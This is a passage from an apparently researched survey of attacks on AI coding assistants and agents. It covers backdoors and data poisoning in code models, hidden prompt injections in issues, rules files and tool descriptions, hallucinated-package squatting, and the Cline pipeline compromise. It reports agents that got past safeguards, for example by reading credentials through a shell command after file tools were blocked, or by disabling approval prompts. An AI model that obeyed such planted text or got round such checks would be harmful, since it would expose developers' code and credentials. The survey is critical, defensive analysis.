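They also attacked a complete assistant, ChatChat, running on two of the models, and report a success rate of 75.92%. This figure also excludes the questions on which the search had already failed. The published percentages correspond to 23 of 28 strings on one model and 23 of 33 on the other, so the attack worked on 23 of the 35 questions (66%) on each model. To avoid spreading bad code, the researchers put the answers on local web pages and had the assistant search those. The experiment therefore provides little evidence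 of how often an assistant would find a planted answer among all the others on the web.

HACKODE is closely tied to the model it was built against. Compressing the model to save memory, as many companies do, disabled about half of the strings that had worked. Zeng and colleagues did not test closed models. The attack also depends on hiding the string in comments. When Zeng and colleagues hid it in variable names instead, success on one model fell from 80% to 11.43%. A harness that removed comments from fetched code might therefore block most of these attacks, but it would also remove explanations the model could use.

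An attacker can also describe the flaw to the model in plain words. Heibel and Lowd (2024), in *MaPPing Your Model*, added fewer than 500 bytes of instructions to programming prompts and tested seven models. One instruction told the model to fix the starting value of a random-number generator, which programmers often do to make an experiment repeatable, but which makes secret keys predictable. The other two told it to write code that printed system information or used up more memory each time the program ran. Five of the seven models carried out all three instructions more than 95% of the time, usually with little drop in the number of programs that passed their tests. No jailbreak was necessary, because each instruction would be reasonable in some programs.

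Heibel and Lowd then wrote a specific instruction for each of 16 security-sensitive tasks. Every model produced the intended vulnerability on at least 12 tasks, and GPT-4o did so on all 16. The researchers ran each task once per model and did not check whether these programs worked.

In Heibel and Lowd's test, the models that were best at programming were also best at following the malicious instructions. Heibel and Lowd placed those instructions inside the user's message, so the test is closer to a developer pasting in a stranger's text than to an assistant fetching a web page. Some training in telling users from tools would not lead a model to distrust text in the user's own message, but it could affect how the model treats fetched text. The pattern would be worrying if it held there too, but it may not.

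### Poisoned training data, from plain sight to disguise

Data poisoning compromises a model before anyone uses it. The attacker publishes flawed code, a model's developer collects it along with millions of other files, and the trained model reproduces the flaw. If the attacker has planted a backdoor, the model produces the flaw only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests tend to miss it.

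*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) traces the idea to work by Schuster and colleagues in 2021. That team trained two early code-completion models to suggest ECB, an encryption mode that can reveal patterns in the data it is supposed to hide. Some versions of the attack affected only a chosen group of developers, identified by a feature of their files such as a copyright notice. The poisoned files contained the insecure code in full, so a static analyser could find them before training.

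Later attacks tried to disguise the vulnerable code. In 2024, Aghakhani and colleagues hid it in docstrings, the descriptive text inside a program. In another version, TrojanPuzzle, they left a word out of the vulnerable code and trained the model to copy it from the trigger. CodeBreaker, also from 2024, used a language model to rewrite the vulnerable code so that it looked different but did the same thing. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that such rewriting can get past five well-known static analysers, language-model detectors and human readers.

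TrojanPuzzle needs a trigger that shares a word with the vulnerable code, and suitable triggers are rare. Rubel and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, removed this requirement. Their poisoned files train the model to consistently map a word in the trigger to a different word in the suggestion. The complete vulnerable code never appears in the files, and the model assembles it only when the real trigger is present. The trigger is a line already in the victims' own files, such as a licence notice, so the attacker never has to alter their prompts.

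They fine-tuned three sizes of CodeGen, an older family of code models, on data that was 2% poisoned. The table shows the share of completions that contained the planted flaw, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Planted flaw | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to files outside a permitted folder | 7% → 64% | 7% → 77% | 6% → 73% |
| Weak encryption mode | 5% → 57% | 9% → 69% | 12% → 13% |
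| Unsafe loading of data files | 5% → 41% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 12% |
| No check of security certificates | 5% → 17% | 4% → 15% | 11% → 22% |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |
| Weak password hashing | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 0% |

The attack is reliable for only one of the six flaws. Rubel and colleagues attribute its failure on cross-site scripting (where a web page runs an attacker's script) to the planted code doing a common job in a rare way, when the model has seen the usual method far more often. An attacker who needs a particular flaw in a particular model may therefore be unable to plant it.

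Disguising the poisoned files worked better than the attack itself. For most of the flaws, the static analyser Semgrep flagged no poisoned files, and its few hits for the others came from code already in the original files. A filter that looked for unusual activity inside the poisoned model did better, removing more than half of the poisoned files by discarding 2% of the training data. Given Semgrep's failure, *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on a different attack, oversimplifies in describing data poisoning as very vulnerable to data cleaning.

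An attacker who trains the model themselves avoids data cleaning altogether. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who fine-tunes an open model, uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face, and advertises it as secure. The backdoor's trigger is the victim's code style, meaning the layout an automatic formatter applies. Of the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, 68% of those that Tran and colleagues could assess enforce a style, so many developers would set off the backdoor just by following their project's rules. In the attack's best result, a poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters left out proper input checks in 95% of completions in the trigger style, and lost less than 5% on standard programming tests.

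### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more clean text for the larger ones. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would put the largest models out of reach.

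For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data, or 260 million tokens here, roughly 600 times as much. One person could plausibly publish 250 documents. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

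In an older experiment, however, larger models needed more poisoned samples. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters needed poison in 3% of its fine-tuning samples, the 13-billion version at least 5%, and the 30-billion version 10%. All three learned from the same dataset, so a larger share also meant more samples. That backdoor required several triggers at once, which may be harder to learn. Souly and colleagues have better evidence on pretraining, but their constant number may not hold for every kind of backdoor.

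Gibberish is also very simple to learn. A model that plants a vulnerability has to recognise a suitable place in the program, write code that works, and get one security detail wrong. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about backdoors that steal data, and notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

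The experiments on code used far more poisoned data. Tran and colleagues prepared between 13,638 and 32,706 training samples for each vulnerability, though an attacker who controls the whole training run has little reason to use fewer. Rubel and colleagues used thousands of poisoned files for their main results, and also tried a tenth as many with the older word-copying attack on the smallest model. In that smaller test, weak password hashing still appeared in 32% of completions with the trigger, against 1% without it, but the trigger no longer affected how often the file-access flaw appeared. A few hundred files can therefore plant some vulnerabilities in a small model during fine-tuning. None of these studies measured the minimum needed to plant a vulnerability in a large model during pretraining.

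### Whether later training removes the flaw

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive the extensive training that a commercial model goes through afterwards. Souly and colleagues tested part of this with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened as they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases.

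They did not test whether backdoors survive the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The earlier findings they review are inconclusive. One team found that gibberish backdoors survived such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors survive more often in larger models, but it had not planted them during pretraining.

For vulnerable code, Rubel and colleagues got good results from fine-pruning, which switches off the parts of a network that are least active on clean data and then retrains the rest. On the smallest model, the file-access flaw fell from 64% of triggered completions to 6–7%, the same rate as without the trigger. Use of the weak encryption mode also fell to its normal rate. One word-copying attack partly survived, with weak password hashing still appearing in 11–15% of triggered completions, down from 68%. The repaired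 models did about as well on programming tests as before.

However, fine-pruning needs a lot of data that the defender knows to be clean. Rubel and colleagues used 3 GB of it, as much as in the original fine-tuning. A defender with that much clean code could have trained on it in the first place. A company that downloads a finished model might have some clean code of its own, but probably not that much.

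Tran and colleagues report that their style-triggered backdoor withstood several defences, including BEEAR, which retrains a model to remove backdoors, and learned prefixes of the kind SVEN uses. Their attacker had thousands of tailored samples and full control of training, so a more persistent backdoor is unsurprising. The result doesn't show that a few hundred files scattered through a public dataset would create an equally persistent one.

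Users can test a model for planted flaws even if they cannot retrain it. Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, which starts from harmless unfinished programs, adds one possible next token at a time, and looks for code structures that recur in the model's completions. A language model then judges whether a recurring structure is vulnerable. Comparing structure matters because a poisoned model may change the variable and file names each time while repeating the same flaw. An earlier scanner that compared exact tokens recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even with a hint about where that code began.

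CodeScan classified 117 models with more than 97% accuracy and needs neither the trigger nor the training data. But the user has to name the vulnerabilities to look for, and the experiment covered three. An attacker who picks an unusual flaw may escape a scan for the usual ones. (The attacker gives something up by doing so, since Rubel and colleagues found that rare code is hard to plant.)

### Access, reach, persistence and traces

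Poisoning a public dataset and publishing a poisoned model both work through training, but they require different access and leave different traces, so the comparison below lists them separately.

| | Access needed | Who receives the flaw | How long it lasts | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared code | Right to commit to the project | Colleagues who ask for the expected feature | Until the code, the model or the way the assistant gathers context changes | A commit under someone's name |
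| Web page | Ability to post where the assistant searches | Anyone whose assistant fetches the page for the expected question | Until the page disappears or the model changes | The page, if the assistant recorded it |
| Public training data | Files that a model's developer will collect and keep | Users of that model whose files contain the trigger | Until retraining removes it or the developer retires the model | One set of files among millions |
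| Published model | Means to fine-tune a model and an account to upload it | Whoever adopts the model and matches the trigger | Until the user replaces or repairs the model | The model and the account that uploaded it |

The hardest target to access is shared code in a closed company, where only staff can commit. An open project may accept a newcomer's code cleanup after a brief review. Public training data is easy to add to, and Rubel and colleagues note that several code datasets set no minimum popularity for the repositories they include. But attackers can't know whether a given developer will train a model on their files, or whether the flaw will survive later changes to the model. An attacker who plans a renaming in shared code or a forum answer can at least test it on a similar assistant first.

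Training attacks can reach the most people, and the trigger determines how many. In the dataset that Rubel and colleagues used, a line from one licence notice appeared in 0.13% of files, while the Apache licence appeared in 8.24%. Using a company's name as the trigger would limit the attack to that company. A more common trigger reaches more victims, but also makes it more likely that one of them will notice. XOXO reaches few developers, but the attacker knows who they are and roughly what they will write.

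Persistence also has a drawback for the attacker. *Beware EviLLM* points out that the behaviour is fixed once the poisoned data is in the model. If the targeted library changes its interface, the planted suggestion becomes useless. Rubel and colleagues tried to avoid this with a trigger that lets the attacker choose the flaw later. It worked well only over stretches of three to five tokens, on the two larger models, and with 10% of the training data poisoned. They saw no practical use for it on models of that size. An attacker can update a renaming or a web page more easily. Vulnerable code that has already shipped stays in the product even if the source of the attack is changed or removed.

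Version control records who renamed a variable, but an investigator has to suspect the renaming first, because the unsafe query appears in a different commit under the victim's name. Štorek and colleagues suggest that assistants log the source of everything they put into the context. This would help with shared code and web pages but not with training data, because a poisoned model's context contains nothing the attacker wrote.

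Assistants' ordinary errors make planted flaws harder to trace. Most of the working programs produced for Wu and colleagues' tasks were vulnerable with no attacker involved, so one more missing check would arouse little suspicion. Planting a flaw still helps an attacker, who knows in advance which flaw will appear and in whose code, and so doesn't have to search for it.

The success rates in all these experiments count flawed suggestions, which a developer may still reject or rewrite. Rubel and colleagues add that many of the flaws in their experiments are exploitable only if input from an attacker reaches the vulnerable line. The share of attempts that would end in an exploitable product must therefore be lower than the published rates, but none of the experiments measured how much lower.

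There is little evidence from outside laboratories. XOXO worked against a commercial product, GitHub Copilot, but the researchers ran the attack in a simulated project with no real victims. HACKODE's answers stayed on local pages, and researchers trained the poisoned models themselves. Zeng and colleagues cite one reported loss, the theft of cryptocurrency from a user's wallet. The news site Cryptopolitan reported it in 2024 under a headline calling it the first case of an AI poisoning attack. Zeng and colleagues treat it as a case of an application relying on malicious outside information, which would make it most similar to the attack using a planted web page. A single news report is weak evidence, and this one describes a theft, not a vulnerability in shipped software.

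Attackers have already gained the kind of access that XOXO requires. Štorek and colleagues cite the backdoor found in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, as an example of the supply-chain attacks that make a malicious contributor realistic. That attack didn't need a coding assistant, but someone with the same access could now make a harmless-looking change that causes a colleague's assistant to write the flaw.

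## Hidden instructions that take over a coding agent

An attacker who takes over a coding agent can do damage sooner than one who gets an assistant to write a flawed query, because the query has to ship before the attacker can exploit it. The agent can already run commands and send data from the developer's machine. Attackers usually take over an agent through indirect prompt injection, which succeeds only if several events happen in sequence.

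### From planted text to damage

The attacker starts by placing text where the agent will read it. On an open project this takes only an account, as with the bug report about the search page. The attacker must also keep people from noticing the text and deleting it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes text that GitHub does not display but that an agent receives in full, such as HTML comments and invisible characters. In July 2026, for example, someone filed what looked like an ordinary crash report with Google's Gemini CLI project. In a hidden comment, the attacker told the agent that checks for duplicate issues to copy the project's access token somewhere it could leak from.

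The agent then has to retrieve the text during a task, and the harness has to pass it on intact. An ordinary request from the developer can trigger the attack. *Trojan Horse* (2026) automatically produces poisoned repositories in which a common task, such as fixing a bug or setting up the software, is enough.

Once the text is in the context, the attack works only if the model treats it as part of the task, so attackers try to make their commands sound like part of the job. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) imagine a developer who asks an agent to fix some failing tests. A tampered test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the agent should put the new key in a source file. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can forge login tokens if the agent complies. The request doesn't look out of place because editing source files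 is the agent's job. Knowing the target also helps. One in five of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments used the real names of the target agent's tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project's automation.

A model that tries to follow a hidden instruction must still produce a working call to a tool that can do what the attacker wants. The harness must allow the call, and the developer must approve it if asked. If the agent can only label issues, the most an attacker can do is make it apply the wrong label.

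Finally, the harness carries out the call with the developer's privileges. Bouras and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning that naming a file or other resource is enough to act on it, no matter who prompted the action. To do damage, the attacker needs something valuable within the agent's reach, such as a credential or the right to change code that other people use.

Let p₁ to p₅ be the chances that placement, retrieval, persuasion, the tool call and the harm succeed, each given that the earlier steps did. Then

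P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 59% of the time. A defence that brings the success rate of any one step close to zero stops the attack. Experiments that give the planted text directly to a model skip the first two steps. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks offline in this way, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. This figure doesn't show how many of the attacks did any damage on GitHub.

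### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The attacker often wants to steal data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", writes that an agent is open to theft if it has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. One of his examples is a tool that used MCP to let agents read public GitHub issues, read the user's private repositories and create pull requests. A stranger could therefore file an issue that led the agent to copy private code into a pull request.

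A coding agent usually meets all three conditions by default. It works on private source code, it has to read text written by strangers to do its job, and it can send data out with any command that reaches the internet. Even a download request can carry stolen data, because the agent can write the data into the web address.

Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the easiest to remove is generally the agent's ability to send data out. A coding agent has to read the source code to be useful at all, and it is of little use on a shared project if it cannot read outside text. It can still do a lot of coding with limited internet access, although a missing package or an unfamiliar library will sometimes hold it up.

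The trifecta explains theft but not sabotage. In the signing-key example, the agent reads hostile text and edits a file. The attacker already has the new key, so the agent doesn't have to find a secret or send anything out, and cutting off its internet access would not prevent the edit.

### Where the text comes in

Each channel gives a different group of people the chance to write to the agent.

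| Channel | Who can write there | How the text reaches the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issues and pull requests | On an open project, anyone with an account | A project's own agents process new items, or a developer asks an agent to work on one |
| README (a project's introductory page) | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | The agent opens it to learn about the project |
| Agent instruction files | The same people | The harness usually loads them automatically |
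| Code comments | Anyone who contributed to the code, including code copied from elsewhere | The agent opens the source file |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or post | The agent searches the web or follows a link |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | The harness includes them in the list of tools |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the program or data behind the tool | The harness adds them after each call |

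**Issues, pull requests and READMEs.** A stranger who plants text in an issue usually targets the maintainers' agents. Nakibly and Babo point out that in a README, the likely attacker is a maintainer and the victim is a visitor whose agent reads the page. They expected most attacks to be in issues and pull requests, since few maintainers want to harm their own users.

Their search covered about 145 million items, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. They found 43 attacks in issues, pull requests and comments, or about one per 3.3 million items, and four in READMEs, or roughly one per 500,000. More than half of the 43 targeted maintainers' own agents. The higher rate in READMEs is uncertain because it is based on only four cases and the README search looked for more hiding methods.

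The true number of attacks must be higher than 47. Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text, so an openly displayed notice like the one about the signing key would not count. The archive they used for comments was also incomplete, and by August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues being filed on GitHub. Searching for suspicious phrases would not have filled the gap. When they tried it on a month of data, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, including 53 pieces of ordinary English that happened to match and 29 security reports or discussions that quoted attacks.

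Most of the hidden text for AI agents that researchers found was harmless. In about two thirds of the 2,281 cases in issues, pull requests and comments, projects were using hidden markers to coordinate their own agents. But anyone who can comment can imitate these markers. Ten projects had markers that recorded approvals or bypassed checks, so a stranger could try to forge an approval without giving the agent a command.

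**Instruction files and code comments.** Instruction files make the persuasion step easier for an attacker because they exist to tell the agent what to do, so the model doesn't have to mistake data for an instruction. Marcus and Hamiel, in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, describe a demonstration by two Nvidia researchers at the 2025 Black Hat security conference. A rules file for the Cursor editor appeared to contain only a request for secure code, but it also held instructions in invisible characters. The researchers hid other instructions in a repository by placing them far to the right of the visible text. The same trick could hide a comment in a source file from a developer who doesn't scroll sideways.

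**Web pages.** Willison describes an attack on Google's Antigravity editor that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025. The attacker hid instructions in tiny type in an online guide to connecting some business software. Antigravity blocked the agent's file-reading tools from opening the file that held the developer's credentials, so the agent read it with a shell command. It could then send the credentials to an outside website because that site was on Antigravity's default list of permitted addresses.

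A tool's description is in the agent's context before the agent calls the tool. Maloyan and Namiot report a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which the description of a data-fetching tool included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials first and pass them to the tool. A model can mistake such an instruction for ordinary documentation of how to make the call. Checking only the tool's code would miss the instruction, because it is in the description and the code may contain nothing unusual.

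A coding agent can't simply ignore tool results, because they show whether its last step worked. Attackers can plant false statements in them as well as commands. *CARI* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers disguised their text as trusted security metadata, much like the forged approvals on GitHub. A model that had learned to ignore every command in a tool result could still act on a false statement about who had approved a change.

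### A taxonomy of attacks and the review behind it

Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 review of 78 studies classifies attacks by delivery, modality and propagation. An attack can be delivered through the user's own prompt, through outside content, or through the protocol that connects the agent to its tools. Its modality, or form, may be plain text, the meaning of code, or images and sound. Propagation describes whether the attack ends with one interaction, persists in the system, or spreads to other repositories and agents.

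A single label such as "issue attack" would hide differences in how attacks spread. In one case the review describes, an attacker put an instruction in an issue or a code comment, and GitHub Copilot responded by changing the editor's settings so that later commands no longer needed approval. A one-off theft could be delivered the same way, but the changed setting would remain after the issue was deleted and would help every later attack. Microsoft fixed the problem in August 2025.

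The taxonomy covers more than prompt injection. For example, it includes XOXO, an attack in which a renamed variable changes the model's answer without giving it any instruction. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that the categories overlap, so the taxonomy is more useful for describing the parts of an attack than for sorting attacks into separate groups.

The review's method is weak. Maloyan and Namiot searched four databases, found 183 papers and kept 78, without repeating any of the experiments. The abstract gives totals of 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while the introduction lists 31 and 12. The abstract dates the studies to 2021–2026, but the stated search ran only from January 2024 to December 2025. The paper reports that 73% of "tested platforms" fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, but describes no tests that would produce this figure. It also rates the risk of five products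 but gives reasons for only three. The categories are still a convenient vocabulary because they don't depend on the counts. The totals, percentages and product ratings need support from the original studies.

### A repository with no malicious code

The harmful part of an attack doesn't have to be in the file that the agent reads. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tests repositories in which that file only calls a malicious script stored in a deeper folder. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated an attack that kept the malicious command out of the repository altogether (*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, 2026). They built it for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems.

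A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent read the set-up notes, installed the required software and tried to use the project. It got an error message about a required initial set-up command, so it ran that command. The script behind the command fetched what looked like a configuration setting from an internet record the attacker controlled, then ran it as a command. This gave the attacker a live command line on the developer's machine, with the developer's privileges. The developer saw only two routine messages about the set-up.

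In terms of the five steps, the attacker put ordinary documentation in a public repository, and the developer's request led the agent to read it. The agent was easy to persuade because running the documented command is a sensible response to the error. The tool call was a normal set-up command, and the harm came from something the agent never saw.

The malicious command was never in the repository, so inspecting the repository could not have revealed it. The attacker could also change the command at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history, so a reviewer could fetch the text and find something harmless, only for the attacker to replace it the next day. But the repository did contain a script that fetched text from the internet and ran it. A careful reviewer would be suspicious of that script even without knowing what it would fetch, and a scanner could look for the same pattern.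 Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they say that no human reviewer or scanner would ever catch the attack.

Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many times they tried the attack or how often it failed, so the demonstration shows only that it can work. Asking the developer to approve the set-up command might not have helped much. Willison discusses an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's requests for approval, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the result in support of its own automatic approval system, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, the set-up command in the 0DIN attack looked far more innocent than the commands in that study.

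Having an agent inspect unfamiliar code carries a similar risk. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* showed that asking Claude Code or Codex to review a third-party library could let an attacker run code on the reviewer's machine.

### Injection and hostile environments

Hall and Engelbrecht call their attack indirect prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes hidden prompts, yet says the repository contained no malicious instructions. "Indirect prompt injection" is a doubtful label because the set-up notes and the error message were in plain view and would have led a human developer to run the same command.

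A model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from everything else it read would not act on the hidden comment in the Gemini CLI issue, since nobody at the project asked the agent to copy a token. The 0DIN attack would probably still work. The developer asked for a running project, and even a model that treated the set-up notes purely as information would learn from them that the project needed the command. It would correctly believe it was carrying out the developer's request but be mistaken about what the command would do. The attack is therefore mainly a case of a hostile environment, although the agent did take the command from the attacker's text.

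An environment can be hostile without containing any instructions. Bouras and colleagues note that a common tool for running Python tests loads the project's own code. If that code is malicious, an agent that runs the tests as the developer asked can execute it without reading any text from the attacker. Some attacks combine instructions with malicious code. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes one by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which Claude Code unpacks a downloaded archive and then runs ordinary code that loads a malicious file from it.

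Willison distinguishes both kinds of attack from accidents, in which an agent deletes the wrong files or clears a production database with no attacker involved. Limiting what the agent can delete would help against all three, but a filter for planted instructions would not prevent accidents.

Defences against hostile environments have the same problem. When Nakibly and Babo removed HTML comments before replaying their attacks, every attack failed. Removing comments would not have stopped the 0DIN attack, which relied on visible text. Training a model to ignore commands from outsiders would help only if the model also treated ordinary set-up steps as suspect, and an agent that refused those steps could not get most projects running.

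A coding agent can therefore do well on injection tests and still have a serious weakness. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models using automatic approval. Willison responded by describing a package whose documentation tells developers to run a helper program before the tests. If the helper steals data, he doesn't see how automatic approval could prevent it. The command would look like thousands of legitimate ones, and the danger would depend on the helper's contents.

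Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a set-up command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. This addresses the agent's real mistake, but the harness would have to run the exact copy it showed. If it downloaded the text again, the attacker could supply a harmless version the first time and a malicious one the second. A sandbox would limit the damage even if everyone misjudged the command, but it would not stop the signing-key attack, because the developer had asked the agent to edit the code.

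## Attacks through packages, plugins and build pipelines

Taking over one coding agent usually exposes one developer's machine. The damage spreads much further when an attacker compromises software that many developers install, because each installation repeats the attack. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack. Coding agents can be involved both because they choose packages and help publish software, and because they are themselves software that people install and update.

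### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, an error called package hallucination. A model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, and it can't look the name up unless the harness gives it a tool to do so. Most real package names combine familiar words, so an invented name can look just as plausible.

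Some invented package names recur because the model computes the same probabilities each time it gets the same question. If one false name is by far the most likely continuation, the model will keep producing it for different users. An attacker who notices such a name can register it, since public registries let almost anyone publish under an unused name. When an agent tries to install a missing package, the error is its best chance of noticing its mistake, and it will probably look for another package. But once the attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds.

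*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) provides the first large count of nonexistent packages in AI-generated code. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 programs in Python and JavaScript for the study. Of the programs' about 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

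These are rates per package, and a program usually needs several. If errors were independent, a program with four packages would have about a 19% chance of including at least one invented name at a rate of 5.2% per package (1 − 0.948⁴). The errors probably cluster, since a model is more likely to invent names for unusual tasks, so the real figure for four-package programs should be lower.

Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the names in all ten runs and never repeated 39%. An attacker can therefore register the names that recur instead of guessing. Only about 13% of the invented names were close misspellings of real ones, so a tool that looks for misspellings would miss most of them.

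The models in the study are from 2023 and 2024 and answered without looking anything up, so its rates are weak evidence about a current agent that can search a registry. The study also counted recommendations, not installations. To test whether people would install a package with an invented name, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered an empty, harmless Python package under a name that models kept inventing. By his count, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. His test shows that such a package can gain many users, but it did not measure how often criminals exploit invented names.

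### Agents that run without a developer

Software projects automate much of the work between an edit and a release with a build pipeline, a series of jobs that test, package and publish the code. On GitHub, GitHub Actions starts a job after an event, such as a new issue, or at a scheduled time, and runs it on a temporary machine. Some jobs hold credentials that can change the repository or publish a release.

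Many projects now run coding agents in build pipeline jobs, for example to sort new issues. The agents run commands without a person approving each one, and a stranger can often start the job just by filing an issue.

Pipelines also import steps from other projects. Red Hat (2026) warns that a pipeline set to use the latest version of such a step runs whatever is on the publisher's main branch at that moment, often with credentials that can change the repository.

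### From an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. In December 2025 its maintainers added a job in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) says the settings let any GitHub user trigger the job and let the model run shell commands.

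The job put the issue's title directly into the model's prompt. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing this on a copy of the repository. A title that looked like a tool's error message got Claude Opus 4.5 to install software that ran code of his choosing. The attack worked every time, though he doesn't report how many times he tried it.

Cline had limited the job to reading the repository and writing to issues, so it could not change any code. However, it shared a cache, where jobs store files to save time, with another job that published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who could run commands in the issue job could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job would use them without checking them. The nightly job had the credentials for publishing on npm, on Microsoft's extension marketplace and on Open VSX, an open-source marketplace.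 Khan points out that these credentials could also publish the ordinary version of Cline, because the marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher and npm ties it to the package.

The dates below come from Khan and Rizwan.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the job that answers new issues |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately through GitHub and by email |
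| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets nothing back but a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the vulnerable jobs and starts replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working npm and Open VSX credentials. Khan forwards the message to Cline |
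| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program on npm |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and then marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. Rizwan reports that the program itself was identical to the previous release. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline's editor extensions, which had been the main concern, were not affected.

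Neither Khan nor Rizwan says how many people installed it. The security company StepSecurity put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, which also says that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Khan's warning about "millions of developers" concerned what an attacker could have done with the credentials for the extension, for which Cline had recently announced 5 million installs. Rizwan calls the actual impact low. Cline has an interest in saying so, but Henrik Plate of Endor Labs agreed in The Hacker News (2026), because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation did not start its background service. The attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

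The attacker probably got in through an issue. Khan infers this from the failed nightly jobs and calls the issue job the most obvious route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test code before he published his findings and used it against the issue job. Rizwan describes the same weakness and says that a third party used the exposed token, but doesn't say who took it or when.

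Cline could have prevented the eight-hour incident. It had 39 days between the private report and the public one, and another eight days before the bad release. The second delay happened because Cline deleted the wrong token and was then misled by npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether old credentials still work.

Cline also removed the agent jobs and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. Its npm releases no longer depend on a long-lived token, and each one carries a signed statement identifying the source code and the job that produced it. Plate advises users to be suspicious when a package that normally has such a statement lacks one. This check would catch a release made with a stolen token, as in February, but not one made by a genuine job that had loaded poisoned files, so Cline needed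 to change its use of caches as well.

Rizwan concludes that giving a model shell access in a pipeline where it reads text from outsiders is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### The vendors' own repositories

Cline is a small company with unusually permissive settings, but researchers from the security company Novee found similar weaknesses in the repositories of much larger companies. They presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, they attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, all in their default configurations, in the GitHub repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In each case, a single GitHub issue from an outsider could start the attack.

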